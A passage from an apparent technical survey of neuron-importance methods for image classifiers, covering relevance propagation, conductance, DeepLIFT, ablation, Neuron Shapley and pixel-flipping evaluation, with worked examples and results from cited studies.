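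Relevance computed with the ε rule exactly matches gradient times activation if the nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε is zero, the denominators include the biases and the backward pass starts from the logit before softmax. Max pooling preserves the match because the gradient and the relevance both go to the largest activation. The α-β rules and rules that spread the relevance of the bias over the inputs do not reduce to gradient times activation. A large ε also breaks the match. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, an ε of 0.1 damped the relevance that passed through neurons with small total inputs.

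For other nonlinearities, Ancona and colleagues proved that the stabilised rule still multiplies the activation by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope f′(z) of each nonlinearity. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero, the slope at z = 0.01 is about 0.25, while the ratio is about 50. In their experiments, relevance in sigmoid networks concentrated on a few features and was no longer meaningful.

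So in a ReLU network, basic-rule relevance has the same saturation and overshoot problems as gradient times activation. Conservation does not prevent this, because the biases receive the remaining relevance. In the overshoot example, the neuron gets 1.1 and the bias gets −1.

### Internal influence

A slope at one point can mislead, so one remedy is to average it over many points. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the influence of neuron j as

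χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ) P(x) dx

where zⱼ is the neuron's activation, g is the part of the network above its layer, and P is a distribution of images. The user chooses P. If it consists of a single image, the score is the plain gradient. If it covers all photographs of cats, the score describes the class.

The user also chooses the output to explain, which need not be a single logit. Leino and colleagues looked for the channel in one of VGG-16's middle layers that most influenced the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". In most of the pictures, that channel responded to the top of the car.

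To explain one image, P can be spread evenly along the line from a baseline image to that image. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their own method with this version, which they call internal influence. Internal influence helps with saturation. In the example above, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the influence is 0.5.

However, the average slope does not account for how far the neuron's activation moved. Suppose a neuron computes y = −x and the network outputs y. Raising the input from a baseline of 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The slope of the output with respect to y is 1 everywhere, so the neuron's internal influence is +1 even though it lowered the output. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, but the same mismatch arises whenever a neuron is less active on the photograph than on the baseline.

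Dhamdhere and colleagues count this as an error, which is fair if the score should measure the neuron's share of the output. But +1 correctly indicates that raising y would raise the output.

### From integrated gradients to conductance

Conductance, the score that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose, combines the average over a path with the movement of the neuron. It builds on integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let x be the image, x′ the baseline and x′ + α(x − x′) the blend of the two, with α running from 0 to 1. The score of pixel i is

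IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

with the gradient taken at each blend in turn. Each small step changes the logit by the sum of slope times movement over all pixels, so the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change from baseline to image. This property is called completeness.

Every effect of a pixel on the logit passes through the neurons of a hidden layer. By the chain rule, the slope for pixel i is a sum over those neurons, yⱼ:

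∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The conductance of neuron j collects its terms from all the pixels:

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Adding up the conductances of a whole layer puts the chain rule back together, pixel by pixel:

Σⱼ Condⱼ = Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The conductances of a layer's neurons are guaranteed to add up to the full change in the logit only if every path from the pixels to the logit passes through that layer. In a network with skip connections, some paths bypass the channels inside a skipped block, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them.

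The table below applies the scores to the three examples, with zero as the baseline input.

| Example | Change in output | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: y = 2x, output min(y, 1), x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong sign: y = −x, output y, x = 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Overshoot: y = x, output max(y − 1, 0), x = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

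In the saturation example, y rises from 0 to 1 while the slope is 1 and from 1 to 2 while the slope is 0, which gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. But the examples are easy tests for conductance because each layer has only one neuron, so any complete method must assign the whole change to that neuron.

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran a tougher comparison on the Inception network, using 20 ImageNet classes in four groups of five. They trained small classifiers on only the filters that each score ranked highest, then measured how well the classifiers distinguished the five classes in a group. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for raw activation. With 20 filters, conductance reached 88% and gradient times activation 84%. There were at most about 400 test images in all, so the gap between these two scores could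 be chance with 20 filters, but it is too large to be chance with five. Filters do well on this test if they distinguish classes, whether or not the network relied on them for its own decisions. Gradient times activation agreed more closely with ablation than conductance did.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, show that a neuron's conductance equals the sum of the contributions of all paths through it, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. In a small fully connected digit classifier, they found a neuron that was active on images of 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3", because the strong positive and negative paths through it nearly cancelled.

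### A cheaper way to compute conductance

As written, the formula requires the slope of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited one analysis to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the problem by moving the sum over pixels inside the integral. The sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂y/∂xᵢ is just the rate at which y changes as α grows, so

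Cond = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

This is integrated gradients for a hidden layer, except that the activations follow whatever curve the changing image produces. Shrikumar and colleagues call it neuron integrated gradients. In practice, one feeds n blends of baseline and photograph through the network. At each blend, one multiplies the slope for y by the change in y since the previous blend, then adds up the products:

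Cond ≈ Σₛ (∂F/∂y at blend s) × (y at blend s − y at blend s − 1)

One backward pass per blend is enough for all neurons in the layer. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) computes this form with Captum, a software library for explaining networks.

The number of blends affects accuracy. In the saturation example, the true value is 1, and 5 blends give 0.8 while 25 give 0.96. Liu and colleagues found that 64 were enough for their digit classifier. They used 512 for a vision transformer, a large image network with a different design. With 128, the sum of its scores for one class differed from the total change in output by 1.8%.

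The extra computation changes little in the layer just before the logits, where the slope is a fixed weight w. Conductance there is w × (y − y′), where y and y′ are the neuron's activations on the input and the baseline. If y′ is zero, this equals gradient times activation. The DeepImportance scores for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 also equal gradient times activation, apart from the bias and the stabiliser, so replacing relevance with conductance would hardly have changed those experiments if y′ were zero.

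### DeepLIFT for hidden neurons

DeepLIFT gets around saturation without an integral. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the image and once on a reference input, and record the difference Δ in every activation. At each nonlinearity, their Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the differences:

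m = Δoutput / Δinput

For linear layers, the multiplier m is the weight. The multiplier M for a hidden neuron y is found by multiplying the values of m along each route from y to the output and adding the products, as in ordinary backpropagation. The neuron's score is Δy × M. In the saturation example, y goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the score is 1. In the overshoot example, the multiplier is 0.1/1.1 and the score is 0.1, and both scores agree with conductance.

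DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. On MNIST, it took about 15 seconds, while neuron integrated gradients took 564 seconds with 10 blends and 1,083 with 100. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would speed up neuron integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale scores are usually close to integrated gradients, particularly in simple networks.

The drawback is that Rescale's scores depend on how the network carries out a calculation. Suppose neurons P and Q have activations of 3 and 1, and references of zero. A network can compute ReLU(P − 1 − Q) directly, or compute ReLU(P − 1) first, subtract Q and apply a second ReLU. Both methods give the same result for all non-negative P and Q. Rescale gives P and Q scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Conductance, with P and Q rising together at constant rates, gives 1.5 and −0.5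 in both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* rejects DeepLIFT and relevance propagation for this reason, since two training runs could reach the same function with different weights.

This matters less when the user wants to know how one particular network carries out its calculation, because a neuron ranking describes a single network. It matters more when someone compares rankings from two trained copies.

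### How the baseline changes the scores

Completeness means only that the scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline, so a neuron's score depends on the baseline and can even change sign. Suppose a neuron detects dark areas and outputs 1 on a black image, 0.8 on a photograph of a blackbird and 0 on a white image. If it feeds the "blackbird" logit directly with a weight of 2, its conductance for the photograph is 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4 with a black baseline and 2 × (0.8 − 0) = 1.6 with a white one. Gradient times activation also gives 1.6, because it implicitly compares the neuron with an activation of zero.

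The blackbird is also a standard example in scoring pixels. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. It lists several remedies, including averaging over a black and a white baseline or over many training images. For the dark-area neuron, the average over black and white would be 0.6.

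Liu and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters by ranking 16,384 paths through one neuron of their digit classifier using black, grey, white and average-digit baselines. On the images where a comparison was possible, the other baselines generally kept more than 80% of the strongest paths found with the black baseline. On a few images, however, nearly all the paths changed sign. The neuron's activation on those images lay between its activations on the two baselines, as in the blackbird example. The strongest paths therefore seem fairly stable when a neuron is clearly more active on the image than on any plausible baseline, but this evidence comes from one neuron in a small network.

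The baseline can matter a great deal in larger networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) rates pixel scores for 500 ImageNet images on ResNet-18. The rating is high when restoring the top-scoring pixels quickly recovers the prediction and removing them quickly destroys it. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The black baseline probably scored lowest because blends with a black image are unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that training does not constrain the network's slopes on such inputs.

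### How the path changes the scores

Even with a fixed baseline, there are many paths from it to the image, and the choice of path can change the scores. In the toy network's term min(A + B, 4), A ends at 6 and B at 4. If both rise together, A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.6. If one rises fully before the other, it reaches the cap alone and scores 4, while the other scores 0. The scores add up to 4 in every case.

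For hidden neurons, this can happen even when the pixel values change along a straight line. A neuron with a strongly negative bias stays inactive until the image is bright enough, so it may activate only after another neuron has reached the cap. Its conductance then depends partly on when it activated, and a different pixel path could reverse the order.

People usually defend the straight line by arguing that certain axioms single it out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states that only path methods satisfy four axioms, including completeness, and that only the straight line also treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. The proof was borrowed from work in economics on dividing a project's cost among its users, and it assumes that more demand never lowers the cost. The equivalent assumption fails for networks,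 because a logit can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the claim by adding another axiom, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proved that integrated gradients is the unique method satisfying other sets of axioms. The straight line is therefore a defensible convention, but the case for it depends on accepting the axioms.

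An alternative, the Shapley value, switches inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over all orders. For min(y₁, y₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, the straight-line path gives the first input the whole output of 1, because it is always the smaller. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both have switched. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, gives the same result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

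Another method moves a neuron's activation directly instead of changing the pixels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind to find the neurons that a language model uses to match verbs to their subjects. If only one neuron in a layer moves, the integral of the gradient exactly equals the change in output from resetting that neuron. A and B would then both score zero, because either one alone is enough to reach the cap.

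Arora and colleagues then replaced the integral with a single backward pass through a linearised copy of the network, a method derived from relevance propagation. It found smaller sets of neurons that reproduced the behaviour in almost all settings. The comparison used only 10 steps for the integral, which may be too few for a model of that size, and language models differ from convolutional networks. Still, the result suggests that axioms alone are not enough reason to choose a neuron score.

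## Scoring neurons by removing them

Ablation measures a neuron's importance more directly than gradients or relevance, which are computed on the intact network. One disables the neuron, runs the network again and measures how much worse it performs. This drop in performance is the neuron's ablation score. Ablation needs no rule for dividing up the output, and it works with measures that have no useful gradient, such as accuracy. But the score depends on which performance measure one uses and on what value replaces the disabled neuron's output.

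### Logit, class accuracy and overall accuracy

Dhamdhere and colleagues measure the drop in the predicted class's logit on a single image. This detects changes too small to affect the decision, whereas accuracy changes only when a decision switches between right and wrong. In the toy network from the first section, removing D lowers the cat logit but leaves the decision the same.

After removing a neuron, researchers can measure the drop in accuracy over all images or separately for each class. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so it can be small even when the neuron matters to a single class. Other dataset-wide scores can have the same problem.

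### What a disabled neuron outputs

The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its output to zero, which is what a ReLU neuron outputs when its pattern is absent. This measures how well the network would do if the neuron never detected anything. Fixing the output at its mean over many images instead measures how much the network relies on differences in that output from image to image. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean replacement deletes the information that varies across inputs and keeps what is constant.

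Suppose a neuron outputs a = 5 on every image, and the next neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where b varies between 0 and 2. The result is normally b. Replacing a with zero makes the result always zero, so the information in b is lost, while replacing a with its mean changes nothing. The neuron looks vital when replaced with zero and useless when replaced with its mean, although it never carried any information about the image. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, so a different bias could replace this neuron.

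The neuron's activation can also be replaced with its activation on a baseline image. The score then measures the effect of the difference between its responses to the photograph and the baseline, as conductance does. In the blackbird example, the drops in the logit therefore match the scores from the previous section, with a drop of 1.6 when the replacement is zero and −0.4 when it is the neuron's activation on a black image. If the replacement is the neuron's mean activation, say 0.3, the logit drops by 1.

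*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six ways to replace the activation of a removed component in a language model. One uses the component's activation on another input, drawn at random. Another uses the constant that minimises the model's loss, the error measure that training reduces.

Replacing a neuron's output with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero, even though the mean keeps the next layer's average input the same. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing sets of channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell significantly faster with the mean than with zero. A likely reason is that many ReLU neurons output zero most of the time. If a channel outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1. Setting it to zero changes its output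 only on that one image, while setting it to the mean also adds a false activation of 1 on the other nine. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) splits the damage into lost information and noise added by unusual activations.

The 2018 study of cumulative ablation could not generally reproduce the finding that setting neurons to zero does less damage than setting them to their mean activation. Zero did less damage in ReLU networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but the mean sometimes did less in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ran both kinds of ablation on seven language models. In the five whose mean activations were close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where many means were far from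 zero, the correlation was 0.541. The choice between zero and the mean therefore matters most for neurons whose average output is far from zero.

### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Some neurons respond strongly to one class and hardly at all to others. They are easy to interpret, so researchers often single them out. Morcos and colleagues asked whether such neurons are also the important ones. They gave each neuron a selectivity index:

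selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on all other classes has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for one that responds to only one class.

Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a fully connected network for MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found no sign that selective channels mattered more. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance,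 and suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network.

They also used ablation to compare whole networks. As neurons were removed, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

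### Neurons that matter to a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but recorded the drop in accuracy for every class. They removed single channels from AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and from ResNet-18. One AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, had a channel that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

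In that network's last convolutional layer, removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half the channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest of 365 noisy measurements will always look large, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of channels as a control. The most affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed actual channels, which supports the view that the losses reflect what individual channels do.

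The two studies are compatible because Morcos and colleagues averaged over classes. Suppose that removing a selective channel lowers accuracy on one of 365 classes by 40 points, while removing an unselective channel lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points. Removing the selective channel lowers overall accuracy by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.5 for the unselective one, but it does far more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where removing more selective channels caused smaller overall drops and larger drops for the worst-hit class.

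The measurements of Morcos and colleagues are still valid, but they don't show that a network could do without its selective neurons. Averaging accuracy across classes explains less of the result on CIFAR-10, where it shrinks a drop in one class only tenfold. On that dataset, the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

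In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) went on to remove groups of channels from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell that class from all others, a test on which guessing scores 50%. They ranked the channels on training images and used separate images to measure the effect of removing groups. Using the same images for both would exaggerate the damage.

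| Channels removed | Ski resort versus the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. Each class therefore depends on a small group of channels, and these groups differ enough between classes that removing one group hardly affects overall accuracy.

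*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar pattern in another vision network. Silencing the face-selective units impaired recognition most for the categories that had activated those units most strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in recognition.

All these experiments disable neurons in a network that learned to rely on them. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues, such experiments cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removing neurons one at a time can mislead when several neurons do the same job.

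### When neurons can replace each other

Suppose two neurons have activations a = b = 1 and the output is f = min(1, a + b). Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both have an ablation score of 0. The scores add up to 0, even though removing both neurons reduces the output from 1 to 0. Ablation can also overcount. If the output is min(a, b), removing either neuron reduces it from 1 to 0, so the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

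The Shapley value solves both problems. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's reward among its members. It averages over orders, as in the previous section, but with neurons instead of inputs. For min(1, a + b), whichever neuron comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half. For min(a, b), each also gets one half, as before.

In the toy network, A and B can fully replace each other in the cat logit, so they share their joint contribution of 4 equally. The values also depend on which performance measure is divided among the neurons. The last column below replaces the cat logit with a score for the correct decision, which is 1 if the cat logit exceeds the dog logit of 5 and 0 otherwise.

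| Neuron | Fall in the logit when removed alone | Shapley value for the logit | Shapley value for the correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1/6 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The decision is correct whenever C is present with A or B. C changes the outcome in two thirds of the orders, so it ranks first, although A and B add more to the logit.

### How Neuron Shapley works

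Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to every filter of a convolutional network. They disable filters by fixing them at their mean output over a set of images, and they do not retrain the network. Let N be the set of all n filters and V(S) the network's performance when only the filters in S are working. The value of filter i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

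The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S, so the formula averages within each size first and then across sizes.

This formula is the only one that divides up the whole performance, gives zero to a filter that never changes performance, gives two interchangeable filters the same value, and, for a sum of two performance measures, gives each filter the sum of its values under the separate measures. Strictly, the values add up to V(N) minus a baseline, the performance with every filter disabled. This baseline is negligible with 1,000 classes but large in a two-class network, where guessing is often right.

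Inception-v3, the ImageNet network in their main experiment, has 17,216 filters, so the number of sets is astronomically large. Ghorbani and Zou make the calculation feasible in three ways:

- **Sampling.** The algorithm shuffles the filters into a random order, disables them one after another and records each drop in accuracy. A filter's average drop over many shuffles estimates its Shapley value without bias.
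- **Early truncation.** Disabling about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin it. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops and counts the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that round. This saves about nine tenths of the work.
- **A bandit algorithm.** Bandit problems are about dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options. Here the aim is to find the top 100 filters, so exact values for the rest are unnecessary. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every filter and goes on sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. It stops when no such filters remain.

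On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit algorithm needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. Its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the full calculation.

Truncation hardly changes the values, because a ruined network has little accuracy left to lose. But the network's fragility limits how much credit replaceable filters can get. Suppose Inception-v3 works normally until a tenth of its filters have been removed and then collapses. A filter that nothing can replace gets credit whenever it is in the first tenth removed, which happens 10% of the time. A filter with one perfect substitute gets credit only if it is in that tenth and its substitute was removed earlier, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Its value would therefore be a twentieth of the irreplaceable filter's, instead of half as it would be without the collapse. In a large network,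 Neuron Shapley mostly measures which filters matter while nearly all the others still work.

### Thirty filters in Inception-v3

Disabling the 10 filters with the highest values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Disabling 20 reduced it to 8%, and disabling 30, or 0.17% of the total, reduced it to chance. Disabling 20 random filters made no difference. However, the top 100 filters tend to be in early layers, which all later layers depend on, so disabling 20 random filters from those same early layers would have been a stricter comparison.

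Ranking by conductance required disabling about twice as many filters as Neuron Shapley to reduce the network to guessing. For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou also compared Neuron Shapley with rankings by the size of a filter's weights, the strength of its response, and how much accuracy drops when only that filter is disabled. In the four classes they show, disabling Neuron Shapley's top filters lowered accuracy more than disabling those chosen by the other methods. For the class "carousel", disabling its top 20 left 8% accuracy, compared with 40% for conductance. They scored each class on only 25 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 4 percentage points. Disabling one filter in an intact network probably changed none of the 25 decisions in most cases, which puts the ranking based on disabling filters one at a time at a disadvantage.

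Researchers can also use Neuron Shapley to look for harmful filters, which have negative values. Ghorbani and Zou trained a SqueezeNet to classify faces as male or female, then scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on PPB, a set of faces with equal numbers of black and white women and men. On images they had not used for scoring, disabling the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy fell only slightly on the kind of faces used in training. When they chose filters by conductance instead, they disabled 105 and reached an average of 88.7%.

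A further test scored the filters of Inception-v3 by how much they helped adversarial attacks, minus how much they helped accuracy on normal images. Disabling the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while normal accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. This is a weak defence, because an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack for the modified network. Disabling the filters also cut the success rate of attacks designed on other networks by 37% on average.

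Newer work suggests that the number of critical neurons depends strongly on a network's training and design. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the 200 hidden neurons of a fully connected MNIST network. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but to 50% otherwise. Dropout seems to distribute computation more evenly across neurons. A SqueezeNet that Ghorbani and Zou trained with dropout withstood the removal of filters better, though removing 30 still ruined its performance.

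*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three neurons can cripple language models with billions of parameters. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that the vision part of a model that describes images failed only after 8% to 26% of its neurons were masked. The studies searched for critical neurons in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they make it unsafe to assume that every vision network depends on a few dozen units.

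### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Even simple ablation takes a lot of computation. Scoring 512 channels on the 36,500 validation images of the places dataset requires about 19 million forward passes. In *PCACE*, Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021) say that Bau and colleagues' class-by-class removal method requires too much computation, and instead rank channels by how strongly their activation maps correlate with the class's logit. Correlation takes less computation, but a channel can correlate strongly with a logit without contributing to it.

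Neuron Shapley took 21 hours on 100 machines for Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou describe conductance as needing about as much computation, at 19 hours, but they computed it separately for each filter. With the shortcut from the previous section, scoring a whole layer on their 100 images, with 50 blends per image, would take only 5,000 backward passes.

More recent applications need less computation. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use the same three techniques on ResNet-18 to preserve what a network has learned when it moves on to a new task. After each task, they freeze the filters with the highest values. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy reached 79.8%, against 64.0% for a rival method that also freezes part of the network but chooses that part without ranking. The full training run took 62 minutes on one graphics processor, compared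 with 50 for the closest competitor on a harder version of the test. Vahedifar and colleagues warn that scoring could still become a bottleneck in very large models.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) locates faulty neurons without sampling. It uses Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass with DeepLIFT's multipliers. However, the scores may depend on how the network carries out a calculation, as DeepLIFT's do.

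The substitute that requires the least computation is the size of the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that removing channels with larger total weights caused bigger drops in accuracy, both overall and in the worst-hit class. Dixit and colleagues found that weight size correlated strongly with Shapley value in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but hardly at all in unpenalised networks with barely enough neurons for the task. For individual weights, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* compared the largest 10% with the 10% whose removal hurt accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

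## Choosing the relevant pixels and altering them

Most methods that score neurons can also score pixels, producing a heatmap of how much each pixel in an image matters to the decision. Gerasimou and colleagues tested their important neurons by altering the pixels with the highest relevance. Such a test depends on choosing the right pixels and altering them in a way that removes evidence without adding any.

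### From a heatmap to a set of pixels

For a colour image, the scores from the three grids must be combined into one score per pixel. With relevance propagation, the three scores are summed. For gradients, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses either the length of the vector of three slopes or the largest absolute slope.

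One then sorts the pixels, either by score or by absolute value, and takes the top share, such as the highest 10%. Sorting by score selects the pixels that are the strongest evidence for the class, while sorting by absolute value selects those with the most influence in either direction. If four pixels score 5, −4, 1 and 0.5, the top two are 5 and 1 by score, but 5 and −4 by absolute value.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) uses a stricter definition, in which a set of pixels is relevant if the class score stays nearly constant when random values replace all the other pixels. The paper proves that finding the smallest such set, or even one close to it in size, is intractable in the worst case, which makes the definition impractical. Heatmaps are heuristics, so researchers have to check whether a heatmap's highest-ranked pixels matter.

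### Following the score as pixels disappear

The usual check is pixel flipping. As *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes it, one ranks the pixels from most to least relevant, replaces them in that order with zeros or random values, and records the prediction score after every step. The better the heatmap, the faster the score should fall. Here is a made-up example, with the probability of "cat" after each fifth of the image has gone:

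| Share of pixels replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, summarise such a curve by the area under it, the deletion score, where lower is better. With straight lines between the points, the area is 0.26 for the heatmap and 0.44 for the random order. Samek and colleagues instead average the fall from the starting score over all steps, including step zero, so higher is better. This average is 0.6 for the heatmap and 0.45 for the random order.

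Replacing pixels one at a time has little effect on a photograph, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, up to 100 patches or 15.7% of the image, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Replacing the patches chosen by relevance propagation lowered the score more than replacing those chosen by gradients or by deconvolution, an older backward method. On one dataset, the gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order. All five researchers had co-written the paper that introduced relevance propagation, though the test's design does not favour their method.

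Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the original pixels back, most relevant first, so a larger area under the curve is better. The two tests can score the same heatmap very differently. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the network to predict "dog", and a heatmap ranks one dog first and the other last. The heatmap scores very well on insertion, because the first dog quickly restores the prediction, but very badly on deletion, because the second dog keeps the prediction high until almost all the pixels are gone.

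*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. The paper also finds that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, while deletion favours sharp ones. A method may therefore win on one test just because it produces the kind of heatmap that test favours.

### What replaces an altered pixel

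The network takes a number at every position, so a removed pixel has to be replaced with another value, and the replacement can look like something. The edge filter from the first section outputs zero everywhere on an all-white image. If someone blackens a square in the middle, the filter outputs 1.5 along the square's right-hand border, where black meets white. Its channel supports "door", so removing pixels has created evidence for a door. A mid-grey square creates less, with outputs of 0.5. (Many programs shift pixel values so that the average colour is zero, so "setting pixels to zero" in those programs produces grey, not black.) Blackening a region also removes nothing if it was already black, like the blackbird in the section on gradients.

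Blurring the square leaves it white and adds no edge. But blurring also keeps much of the information in a region, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they use a constant colour for deletion. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because a classifier could mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon.

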